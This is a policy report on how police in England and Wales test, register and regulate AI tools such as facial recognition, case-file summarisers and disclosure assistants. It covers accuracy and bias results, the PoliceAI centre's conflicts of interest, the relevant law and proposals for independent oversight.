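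Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reported a company announcement that the restarted system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. With a watchlist of 1,800, NPL's rate would predict about six false alerts. The difference may arise because faces on a real street get lower scores, so the same threshold produces fewer matches, both true and false. That would also fit the Cambridge result. The announcement can't show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows they were there.

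### Retrospective facial recognition

Retrospective facial recognition compares a still image of an unknown person with stored custody photographs. A false match may therefore make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software on the Police National Database, using photographs of the same 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It also ranks somebody first when the right person isn't there, so the number of false matches officers see depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false matches but missed about 8% of the correct ones. At 0.70, it missed almost none but returned a false match in a third of the searches for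 people who weren't in the database.

| Group | False matches at 0.80 | Correct matches missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| All women | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| All men | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 7.9% |
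| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 8.6% |

No single threshold works equally well for every group. A higher one produces fewer false matches for Black women, but the software then misses Black men more often than any other group. The real database is also over 100 times larger than the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, the false-match rate in the test was only 0.2%, but if chance resemblances increase in proportion to the number of photographs, very roughly one in five searches of the real database would return a false match.

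The trade-off caused a dispute among the police. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the NPCC raised the threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the next month. (The data regulator learned of the bias only late in 2025, as the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complained.)

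Of every 100 searches, 42 that used to return possible matches now returned none. The strength of the forces' complaint depends on how many of those 42 had included the right person in their results, which the reported documents don't show. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but it is not known how many innocent people they had questioned.

The Home Office chose software by Idemia as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that it made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At 7,727, for example, the software missed 9.8% of correct matches for Black women and 1.7% for Asian men.

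This is an excellent result, but the photographs were sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred face from a car park camera would probably score lower against its true match, and a force might then lower the threshold into the range where false matches occur. A perfect score doesn't show where a product starts to fail, so NPL or the AI Lab should repeat the test with typical CCTV images.

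### Scoring work with no single right answer

NPL could mark every facial recognition result right or wrong because it knew who each volunteer was. A summary is harder to mark, since two good detectives might summarise the same file differently. People at the workshop agreed that testers should compare the software with human experts, but asked how good the humans needed to be.

Automatic scores are an unreliable way to check AI-written summaries. One common measure, ROUGE, counts how much of a human reference summary reappears in the machine's version. If the reference is "the tenant said the neighbour hit him first" and the machine writes "the neighbour said the tenant hit him first", every word matches. The machine's summary therefore gets full marks on a simple word-by-word version of ROUGE, even though it reverses the accusation. Another measure, BERTScore, compares meanings instead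 of exact words, but Ogbonna and colleagues warn that it can also miss the intent and impact of a mistake.

The brief recommends weighting errors by the harm they could do. Testers could ask several officers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer to list the facts that a summary of each file must contain. The testers would then count the facts the software left out and the statements the file doesn't support. If leaving out a street name adds one penalty point and leaving out a witness's retraction adds 20, a summary with five trivial gaps scores better than one with a single serious gap. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the testers can at least publish them.

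Disclosure tools are difficult to test, partly because the officers' decisions used as correct answers may be wrong. A force could test a tool on a closed case by comparing its results with the items that officers disclosed at the time. But if the tool found a message that officers should have disclosed but missed, the test would count that finding as an error. An independent reviewer therefore has to reread the items on which the tool and the officers disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.

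How officers use the output also needs testing. In the workshop's trial of video summaries, people preferred bullet points with timestamps to a smooth narrative, because they could check each point and were less likely to read a story into the summary. The brief warns that saved time does not prove success, since officers may work faster because they have stopped checking the output. It recommends starting with less sensitive cases, such as shoplifting, before moving to sexual offences.

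### Seventy tools

PROBabLE Futures has also tried to find out which tools exist. The team, led by Northumbria University, spent a year building an interactive map and interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, oversight bodies, academics and suppliers between May 2025 and January 2026. It published interim results in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Lawal and colleagues, 2025) and a full report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, in June 2026.

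Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) identified 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system, of which 27 were live and about 34 were on trial. Commercial suppliers made 52% of the 70. The figures don't show how many officers use each tool. No public body kept a list of these tools, so the researchers had to compile their own and may have missed some.

The researchers found that AI was already useful for tasks such as transcription, redaction and crime analysis, but only where it was carefully designed for a defined problem and thoroughly evaluated. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of tools that had passed an independent test. One of the report's 26 recommendations is for independent national evaluation of AI "beyond facial recognition", which suggests that such testing was rare for other kinds of AI. Others are for stronger testing standards when police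 buy software and for research into tools that use one another's output.

The team also found that people who are meant to check a tool's output often don't really do so, and that they may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. For example, if a tool makes mistakes in 10% of files and wary officers catch 95% of them, mistakes remain in 0.5% of files. If a better tool makes mistakes in only 1% of files, but officers trust it and catch just half, mistakes still remain in 0.5%.

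#### When one tool feeds another

Errors can also build up when police link tools together. Suppose one tool transcribes a voice message, a second translates the transcript and a third summarises the translation. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for only about 86% of messages (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), even though each tool would look reliable in its own test.

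In practice, the tools' errors are unlikely to be independent. If all three tools failed on the same muffled recordings, up to 95% of messages could still come through correctly. Measuring the actual rate requires running the whole chain on the same recordings and comparing the final summaries with the originals.

Checks between the steps make the whole chain much more accurate. If an officer or translator caught four-fifths of the errors after each step, each step would be right 99% of the time and the whole chain about 97% of the time. But the checks take time, and a force that links tools together to save time may want to drop them.

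### Who tests independently

By early December 2026, PoliceAI had apparently published no evaluation of any tool. Its pilots with digital evidence were due to run throughout 2026–27, so their results may not be ready yet. The Home Office and national policing bodies commissioned the facial recognition reports from NPL. The College has planned an *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* with the consultancy Crest Advisory and two police forces, but it focuses on productivity.

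PoliceAI has a conflict of interest because its job, in the NPCC's words, is to "identify, test and roll out" AI tools. If its Lab finds a serious fault, the centre may miss its rollout date and the government may miss its target of six million hours. Even honest staff may give a promising product the benefit of the doubt.

A rule for facial recognition reduces this problem. In *Police*, a written answer given in April, Jones (2026) said that algorithms the Home Office supplies or funds must be independently tested for bias. The government does not appear to have made the same rule for language models. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* guidance says that a force's product will "almost certainly" need independent evaluation before a national rollout, and recommends considering it for higher-risk tools. It also suggests asking suppliers to pay for the evaluation. If they did, it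 would be important that the evaluator could publish a bad result without the supplier's consent.

The PROBabLE Futures academics are obvious candidates to do more of this testing, and they have already criticised police practice in public. But the government is due to provide £3.4m over four years for their work with PoliceAI, so they are not entirely separate from the centre. For the largest rollouts, PoliceAI could ask NPL or another outside body to keep a set of test files that neither the Lab nor the suppliers have seen, and to run each product on them before national adoption and after every major update.

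## The public register, the law and outside scrutiny

PoliceAI is supposed to publish a register of the AI tools that police forces use, because even careful testing does little for the public if nobody outside the police can find out that a tool exists. The government promised the first version by autumn 2026, but by early December there was no public sign of it.

### What the register should show

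The government said in the factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* that each entry in the register would set out what a tool does, why the police use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce them. It also promised that entries would explain how forces checked that a tool was reliable before using it in live operations. PoliceAI is building the register with CENTRIC, a security and policing research centre at Sheffield Hallam University.

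With no published entry to describe, an invented one for CCTV search software gives an idea of the format:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What the tool does | Finds people and vehicles in recorded footage by features such as clothing colour |
| Why the police use it | To reduce the time officers spend watching CCTV |
| Risks | It may miss a suspect, especially in poor light |
| How the force reduces them | An officer checks every match and repeats important searches with fewer filters |
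| Checks before use | Staff compared its results with 20 hours of footage they had watched in full |

This would be enough to tell a resident roughly what the local force is doing. A defence lawyer would also want the software version and its recall in that 20-hour test. The government has said the register will show which models the police use, but has not promised error rates. Without them, a force could fill in every field and reveal very little, for example by giving the risk as "errors" and the safeguard as "human review".

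The timetable for the register was uncertain from the start. At the launch, Jones said CENTRIC would help produce it "by, I hope, the autumn", but *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, published the same day, presented the timing as a commitment. PoliceAI and police leaders were then still working out what forces should have to disclose, which may explain the delay.

### Whether forces have to complete it

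Jones told the launch audience that all forces "will need to complete this registry and keep it updated". The factsheet, published a day earlier, used weaker wording. The government "expects" all chief constables to complete the register and "will act" if they don't. Statewatch's *England and Wales*, published in August by a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, took this wording to mean that the register would not be compulsory.

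Statewatch seems to be right about the law. Neither Jones nor the factsheet cited a power to make a chief constable complete the register, and PoliceAI has no such power. The government could put some pressure on forces by refusing to subsidise unregistered tools. That would work for tools bought through PoliceAI, but it would have less effect on software that forces buy from their own budgets, which is how they have paid for most of their AI so far.

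The Home Office doesn't seem to have its own list to check the entries against either. When an MP asked it in March to publish the names of companies that supply AI to the police, Jones replied that forces do their own purchasing, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police* (2026). Forces don't have to tell the department when they use live facial recognition, Jones said in January, although national guidance requires them to give the public notice.

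The forces' record on an earlier promise of openness is discouraging. In 2023, all 43 signed up to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template for publishing information about algorithms. Around the start of December 2026, Anna Cardoso of Liberty told a London Assembly committee that very few were using it, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Transparency 'really important' as Met Police expands use of AI* (2026). Forces face no penalty for failing to fill in the forms, so the task is easy to put off.

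When the register is published, the PROBabLE Futures map of 70 tools can serve as a rough check on it. The map also covers prisons, probation and prosecutors, so the totals should not match. But if the register omits a tool that researchers found in a particular force, someone can ask that force why.

### What freedom-of-information exemptions could hide

The government expects the register's disclosure policy to "align with FOI exemptions". The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to information that public bodies hold, subject to exemptions. The most relevant exemptions here protect law enforcement, commercial interests and national security. In most cases, a force using an exemption must also weigh the public interest in releasing the information.

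Some secrecy is reasonable. If a force published the exact score at which its deepfake detector flags a video, offenders could adjust their fakes until they scored just below it. The force could withhold that score and still say that it uses a detector. But it might leave the whole entry off the register, arguing that criminals would benefit from just knowing about the detector. A supplier might object on commercial grounds to publishing poor test results.

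Someone whose freedom-of-information request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, but a reader of the register would not know that an entry was missing and so could not challenge the omission. Each force could largely fix this by publishing how many tools it had withheld and the exemption it relied on for each. An outside reviewer could then examine the withheld entries in private.

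Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute for a register. The London Assembly committee heard that they were producing too little information about how the police use AI. People also have to know roughly what to ask for, and to ask 43 forces separately. Public information is also limited in the European Union, where high-risk systems for policing and border control are exempt from many of the transparency rules for its equivalent register, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

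### The law that already applies

Statewatch wrote that police use of AI in England and Wales has no specific legal basis. That is broadly true, since no Act deals specifically with police AI, but general laws apply to it and some are strict. The police also work under much guidance, which is easy to confuse with law.

| Source | Status | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act 2018 | Binding | Use of personal data must be lawful, fair and no more than the purpose needs |
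| Equality Act 2010 | Binding | The force must not discriminate, and must consider the tool's effect on different groups |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Binding | Any interference with privacy must have a legal basis and be proportionate |
| Rules of evidence and disclosure | Binding | A judge can exclude unfair evidence, and the defence must receive material that may help it |
| College of Policing professional practice | Guidance | Officers should follow it unless they have a good reason not to |
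| Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing | Voluntary principles | Forces "should pay due regard" to them |
| AI guidance for project leads | Guidance | Practical help with choosing and testing tools |

Data protection law applies to personal data in AI-written text. Police must keep this data accurate and, as far as possible, separate facts from personal assessments. An AI summary that presented a neighbour's suspicion that a man was violent as fact could breach both rules. Forces must also assess the privacy risks before starting any high-risk use of personal data.

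The courts have already applied the equality duty to police AI. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The court found it understandable that the supplier had kept details of the software confidential for commercial reasons, but held that this did not relieve the force of its duty, which the force could not delegate. A PoliceAI test would give a force much better evidence than South Wales Police had, but the chief constable would still have to consider whether the result held for the force's own use of the tool.

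The rules of evidence fit language models less well. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair. Judges have also long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. That presumption makes some sense for a breathalyser, where a wrong reading usually means a fault. But a language model can produce false statements while working as designed, so showing that it was working properly proves very little about whether its output is accurate.

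The guidance is more specific about AI than the law is, but much weaker. The Covenant commits police to principles such as fairness, transparency and explainability, according to Parallel Parliament's *Law and Order* (2026). All chief constables have signed up to it, but they still decide which tools to deploy, as Jones told MPs in February. The College of Policing's guidance for project leads, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, "does not introduce new obligations". According to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026), Jones said in June that the government had issued no specific guidance on the ethical use of surveillance technologies, though police still had to obey the general law.

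Binding law also has a practical weakness here, because people have to notice a breach before they can complain about it. Ed Bridges, who brought the South Wales case with Liberty's support, knew about the cameras, but someone whose case file went through a summarising tool may not know that it did.

### The facial recognition framework

The government plans a new law on facial recognition and similar technologies. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced it in July 2025, and the King's Speech of May 2026 confirmed that it would be part of the Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. The Home Office consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026. When a committee pressed Mahmood in July about the delay, she said the policy was not settled and that she wanted a framework flexible enough to keep up with the technology (Biometric Update's *UK home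 secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*).

Some of the pressure for a new law has come from people who want police to use the technology. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the present law gives the public too little confidence that police use the technology responsibly, and police too little confidence to use it where they should. A cautious chief constable may avoid a lawful use because the legal limits are unclear.

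The government published its response to the consultation on 4 November. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promised:

- specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use these technologies
- a new independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards, and takes over the work of existing overseers
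- measures to keep the rules for police and private companies consistent.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, currently oversees police use of these technologies. On 17 November he welcomed the plans, including a new statutory code of practice, but listed several gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the Act itself, who would decide whether a given technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. The Bill had not reached Parliament when he wrote, and apparently still had not by early December.

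#### Whether it reaches the other tools

Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (2026) records that in January Siân Berry, a Green MP, asked Mahmood whether the framework would be too narrow. She was worried about border officials, councils and private companies. The November response partly addressed that concern but did much less about the range of tools.

In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office asked whether the framework should cover object recognition and "inferential" tools, which estimate something about a person, such as their emotions. If it does cover object recognition, it could apply to software that searches CCTV for a black fleece. But the November response refers to "biometric and overt surveillance technologies". Software that translates messages, ranks documents for disclosure or drafts a case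 summary is neither, so the framework probably won't apply to it.

Facial recognition has had more independent testing than any other police AI, and the Police Reform Bill is due to give it specific rules and a regulator. But PoliceAI plans to take case-file and disclosure assistants to every force in 2027 under the general law, although they have no published test results.

To avoid this, JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, proposed that the law cover any tool that police use to identify, classify, match, monitor, profile or infer information about people, whatever technology it uses. That would include a system that scores how likely someone is to reoffend, and perhaps a model that summarises the evidence against a suspect. But almost any police database "classifies" people in some way, so Parliament would need to exempt routine software or apply lighter rules to it.

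Webster's statement suggests that Parliament will be able to add technologies to the framework later, though whether these can include text tools will depend on the Bill's wording. The Bill could also cover text tools through the National Police Service. Mahmood told MPs in January that the service would set "very high standards" for AI and data, according to Parallel Parliament. She did not say whether chief constables would have to follow them.

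### What Liberty and Statewatch want

Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* makes eight demands of the government. The police had met few of them by December 2026.

| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full openness about police use of AI | Register promised but apparently not published |
| Binding rules on the data that police put into AI | General data protection law only |
| Compulsory independent testing, before and during use | Bias testing required for facial recognition that the Home Office supplies or funds |
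| A named person accountable for each AI-assisted decision | Chief officers answer for the tools; no AI-specific law for individual decisions |
| Training for every officer who uses AI | A ten-minute national course on Copilot |
| A traceable record of how each decision was reached | Depends on the force and the software |
| A right for people affected to know and to challenge | Agreed in principle for defendants, as part of disclosure reform |
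| An independent regulator with enough resources | Planned for biometrics and similar technologies |

Most of these are sensible, but two would need careful drafting. If the right to know covered every "AI-assisted decision", police might have to notify everyone whose 101 call a machine had transcribed. People would soon ignore such notices. The right would be more useful if it applied to decisions with serious consequences, such as an arrest, a charge or a refusal to investigate.

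A traceable record of "how decisions were reached" is also difficult to produce for language models, because nobody can yet reliably explain why a model chose one sentence over another. But the police could record the documents and instructions given to the model, the software version, the output and the officer's changes. That record would probably be enough for most challenges, because the main questions are usually whether the output was right and who relied on it.

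Statewatch was more worried about the gap between what police can already do and what the law controls. It quoted Webster's warning that forces were buying powerful technology "without fully understanding the capabilities", and his finding of "no evidence" that they followed a national model for such purchases. It also cited Sir Andy Marsh, the head of the College that hosts PoliceAI, who said the centre should test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire", and that police needed AI in their daily work "like heroin into the bloodstream". Although these are figures of speech, they explain why critics doubt that the centre would be quick to stop a popular tool.

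### The case made by the government and its supporters

The government replies that responsible use and fast adoption depend on each other. At the launch, Jones warned of a "legal and reputational backlash" if police failed to win communities' support, and said the public had a right to know which AI tools police have and how they use them. In her February answer she argued that PoliceAI would give chief constables evidence they currently lack, and that filling in the register would encourage them to think about each tool's risks. The second point is fair, because someone who has to write down how a tool might fail may realise that nobody has checked.

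The launch announcement included support from outside government. Blair Gibbs, director of the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, said the UK could lead the world in using AI "within a democratic policing model". He wanted PoliceAI to bring in outside experts and make decisions quickly. Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, complained that some of the loudest voices had focused on the risks without giving equal attention to the benefits.

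Wain has a point, because delay can also harm people. If a good translation tool would help police find a trafficked woman this month, a year of extra approvals could do her great harm. But the argument depends on the tool being good, and it supports quick testing as much as quick adoption. The government also chose which comments to publish in its announcement, so they are not much evidence of what experts in general thought.

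Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, called PoliceAI "a single accountable body for the service". PoliceAI is a single place to ask for advice, but chief officers remain accountable for the tools they use.

### Whether PoliceAI can also be the overseer

There are good reasons to give PoliceAI some oversight work. Its staff will work directly with the tools and know which ones failed in the sandbox. Forces may be more candid with colleagues trying to help them than with a regulator that might punish them. PoliceAI already exists, whereas a new regulator would need an Act, a budget and scarce technical staff.

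One objection to PoliceAI acting as an overseer is that it is under pressure to meet rollout targets. A more basic objection is that it lacks the powers an overseer needs. Even if it were completely impartial, it could only advise. It can't demand records from an unwilling force, order a chief constable to stop using a tool, or rule on a complaint from somebody the tool has harmed.

Other bodies do have such powers, but each covers only part of the problem. The Information Commissioner can order a force to stop breaking data protection law. The Independent Office for Police Conduct deals with misconduct, and the inspectorate can examine how a force works. Webster's office covers biometrics and cameras. None has the specific job of checking whether a disclosure assistant is missing evidence that would help defendants. The planned oversight body would merge some of these roles, though the ICO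 insisted in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must stay at the centre of the system for biometrics.

Forensic science is a useful precedent. For more than a decade, the Forensic Science Regulator set quality standards without legal power to enforce them, and many police units were slow to comply. In 2021 Parliament gave the regulator a statutory code and the power to stop work that creates a substantial risk to the course of justice. AI that selects or summarises evidence can create the same kind of risk, and there is little reason to expect a voluntary system to work better for AI than it did for forensics.

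A regulator need not slow adoption much. It could require independent tests for high-risk uses, inspect a sample of forces and order them to stop using a tool when it found a serious fault. If it had to approve every tool in advance, forces could wait months for harmless software. PoliceAI would carry on testing, buying and advising. The simplest route would be to extend the planned oversight body's remit to AI that affects evidence or decisions about individuals, provided the government paid for the extra staff. Liberty rightly insists that such a body must be independent of government as well as of the police, because the Home Office has its own savings target to meet.

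PoliceAI could weaken this case by publishing a poor result for a tool that forces like and postponing the tool's rollout. That would be good evidence that it can put accuracy ahead of its targets.

A regulator would also need a way to correct mistakes. Webster told the New Statesman (2026) that facial recognition will misidentify people and that the police need "a system for how we deal with it". The same applies to mistranslated messages, although someone arrested because of one may find it much harder to discover what went wrong.

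Some scrutiny is local. Elworthy (2026), in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, reported in November that independent experts would examine the Cambridgeshire force's AI. In London, the Mayor, Sir Sadiq Khan, blocked a proposed two-year deal for Palantir to automate intelligence analysis for the Metropolitan Police, according to Enfield Dispatch. An elected overseer can therefore stop a large purchase, but most areas have nobody with a mayor's staff and public profile. Having 43 local panels would also recreate the duplication that PoliceAI is meant to end.

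### What the public thinks

Before it became PoliceAI's partner on the register, CENTRIC surveyed more than 10,000 members of the public about AI in policing. It published the results in October 2025. The Home Office's own survey on facial recognition and similar technologies covered a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

The larger sample is most useful for comparing groups. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and of each sample, CENTRIC would have about 500 respondents from that group and the Home Office about 196. With simple random sampling, the margin of error for the group would be about 4 percentage points in the CENTRIC survey and 7 in the Home Office survey. This matters because the groups most likely to suffer from a biased tool are often small. But a large sample doesn't help if the people who agree to take part differ from those who don't,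 so how researchers recruit people is at least as important as how many they recruit.

CENTRIC's experience should help it write a register that ordinary people can understand. It will now work for PoliceAI on a project meant to raise public trust, so another organisation should probably run any survey of whether the register has succeeded.

In a Police Foundation poll, support for police technology varied with the wording of the question. About eight in ten Londoners supported "adopting new forms of technology as part of police work", but only 33% supported police using AI "generally", while 40% opposed it. Asked who was better at using technology, 34% of Londoners said criminals and 19% said the police.

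Supporters of PoliceAI can cite these figures as evidence that people like technology when it has a clear purpose, and critics can cite them as evidence that police have no general mandate for AI. "Generally" covers everything from typing up notes to predicting who will commit a crime, and someone could reasonably want one and not the other. Cardoso told the London Assembly committee that trust in police AI is "downstream from public trust in policing themselves". If so, a good register will help only a little where people already distrust the force.

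### The Home Affairs Committee inquiry

Parliament is now looking at the whole subject. On 25 November 2026 the Home Affairs Committee, which investigated the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban, opened an inquiry into technology in policing. In the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), it asked for written evidence on five main questions:

1. How effectively are forces using technology and data, and how are they adopting AI?
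2. What are the biggest barriers to using them better?
3. Will the government's police reforms help, and will they save money?
4. What safeguards would keep police data and systems secure?
5. What governance would keep police use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence?

The committee is as interested in the police using too little technology as in their misusing it. Its summary of the inquiry, UK Parliament's *Technology in policing*, repeats the White Paper's complaint that forces are "radically under-utilising" technology and data. But the committee is sceptical about large national projects, and points to attempts to modernise the Police National Database that ended because they could not meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality. Its chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked whether a more centralised approach would bring greater benefits sooner and at lower cost.

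The fifth question is an obvious place for Liberty, Statewatch and the government to argue about a regulator, although the committee did not mention PoliceAI or the register by name. Under the first question, the committee could ask how many hours AI has actually freed. It can question ministers and police chiefs in public and publish what it learns, but it can't force the government to accept its recommendations.

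Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027, and the committee will probably hold hearings before it reports. PoliceAI's digital evidence pilots are due to end in March, with the national rollout also planned for 2027. Unless the committee works quickly or the rollout is delayed, forces may have signed contracts for the tools before MPs recommend how to govern them.
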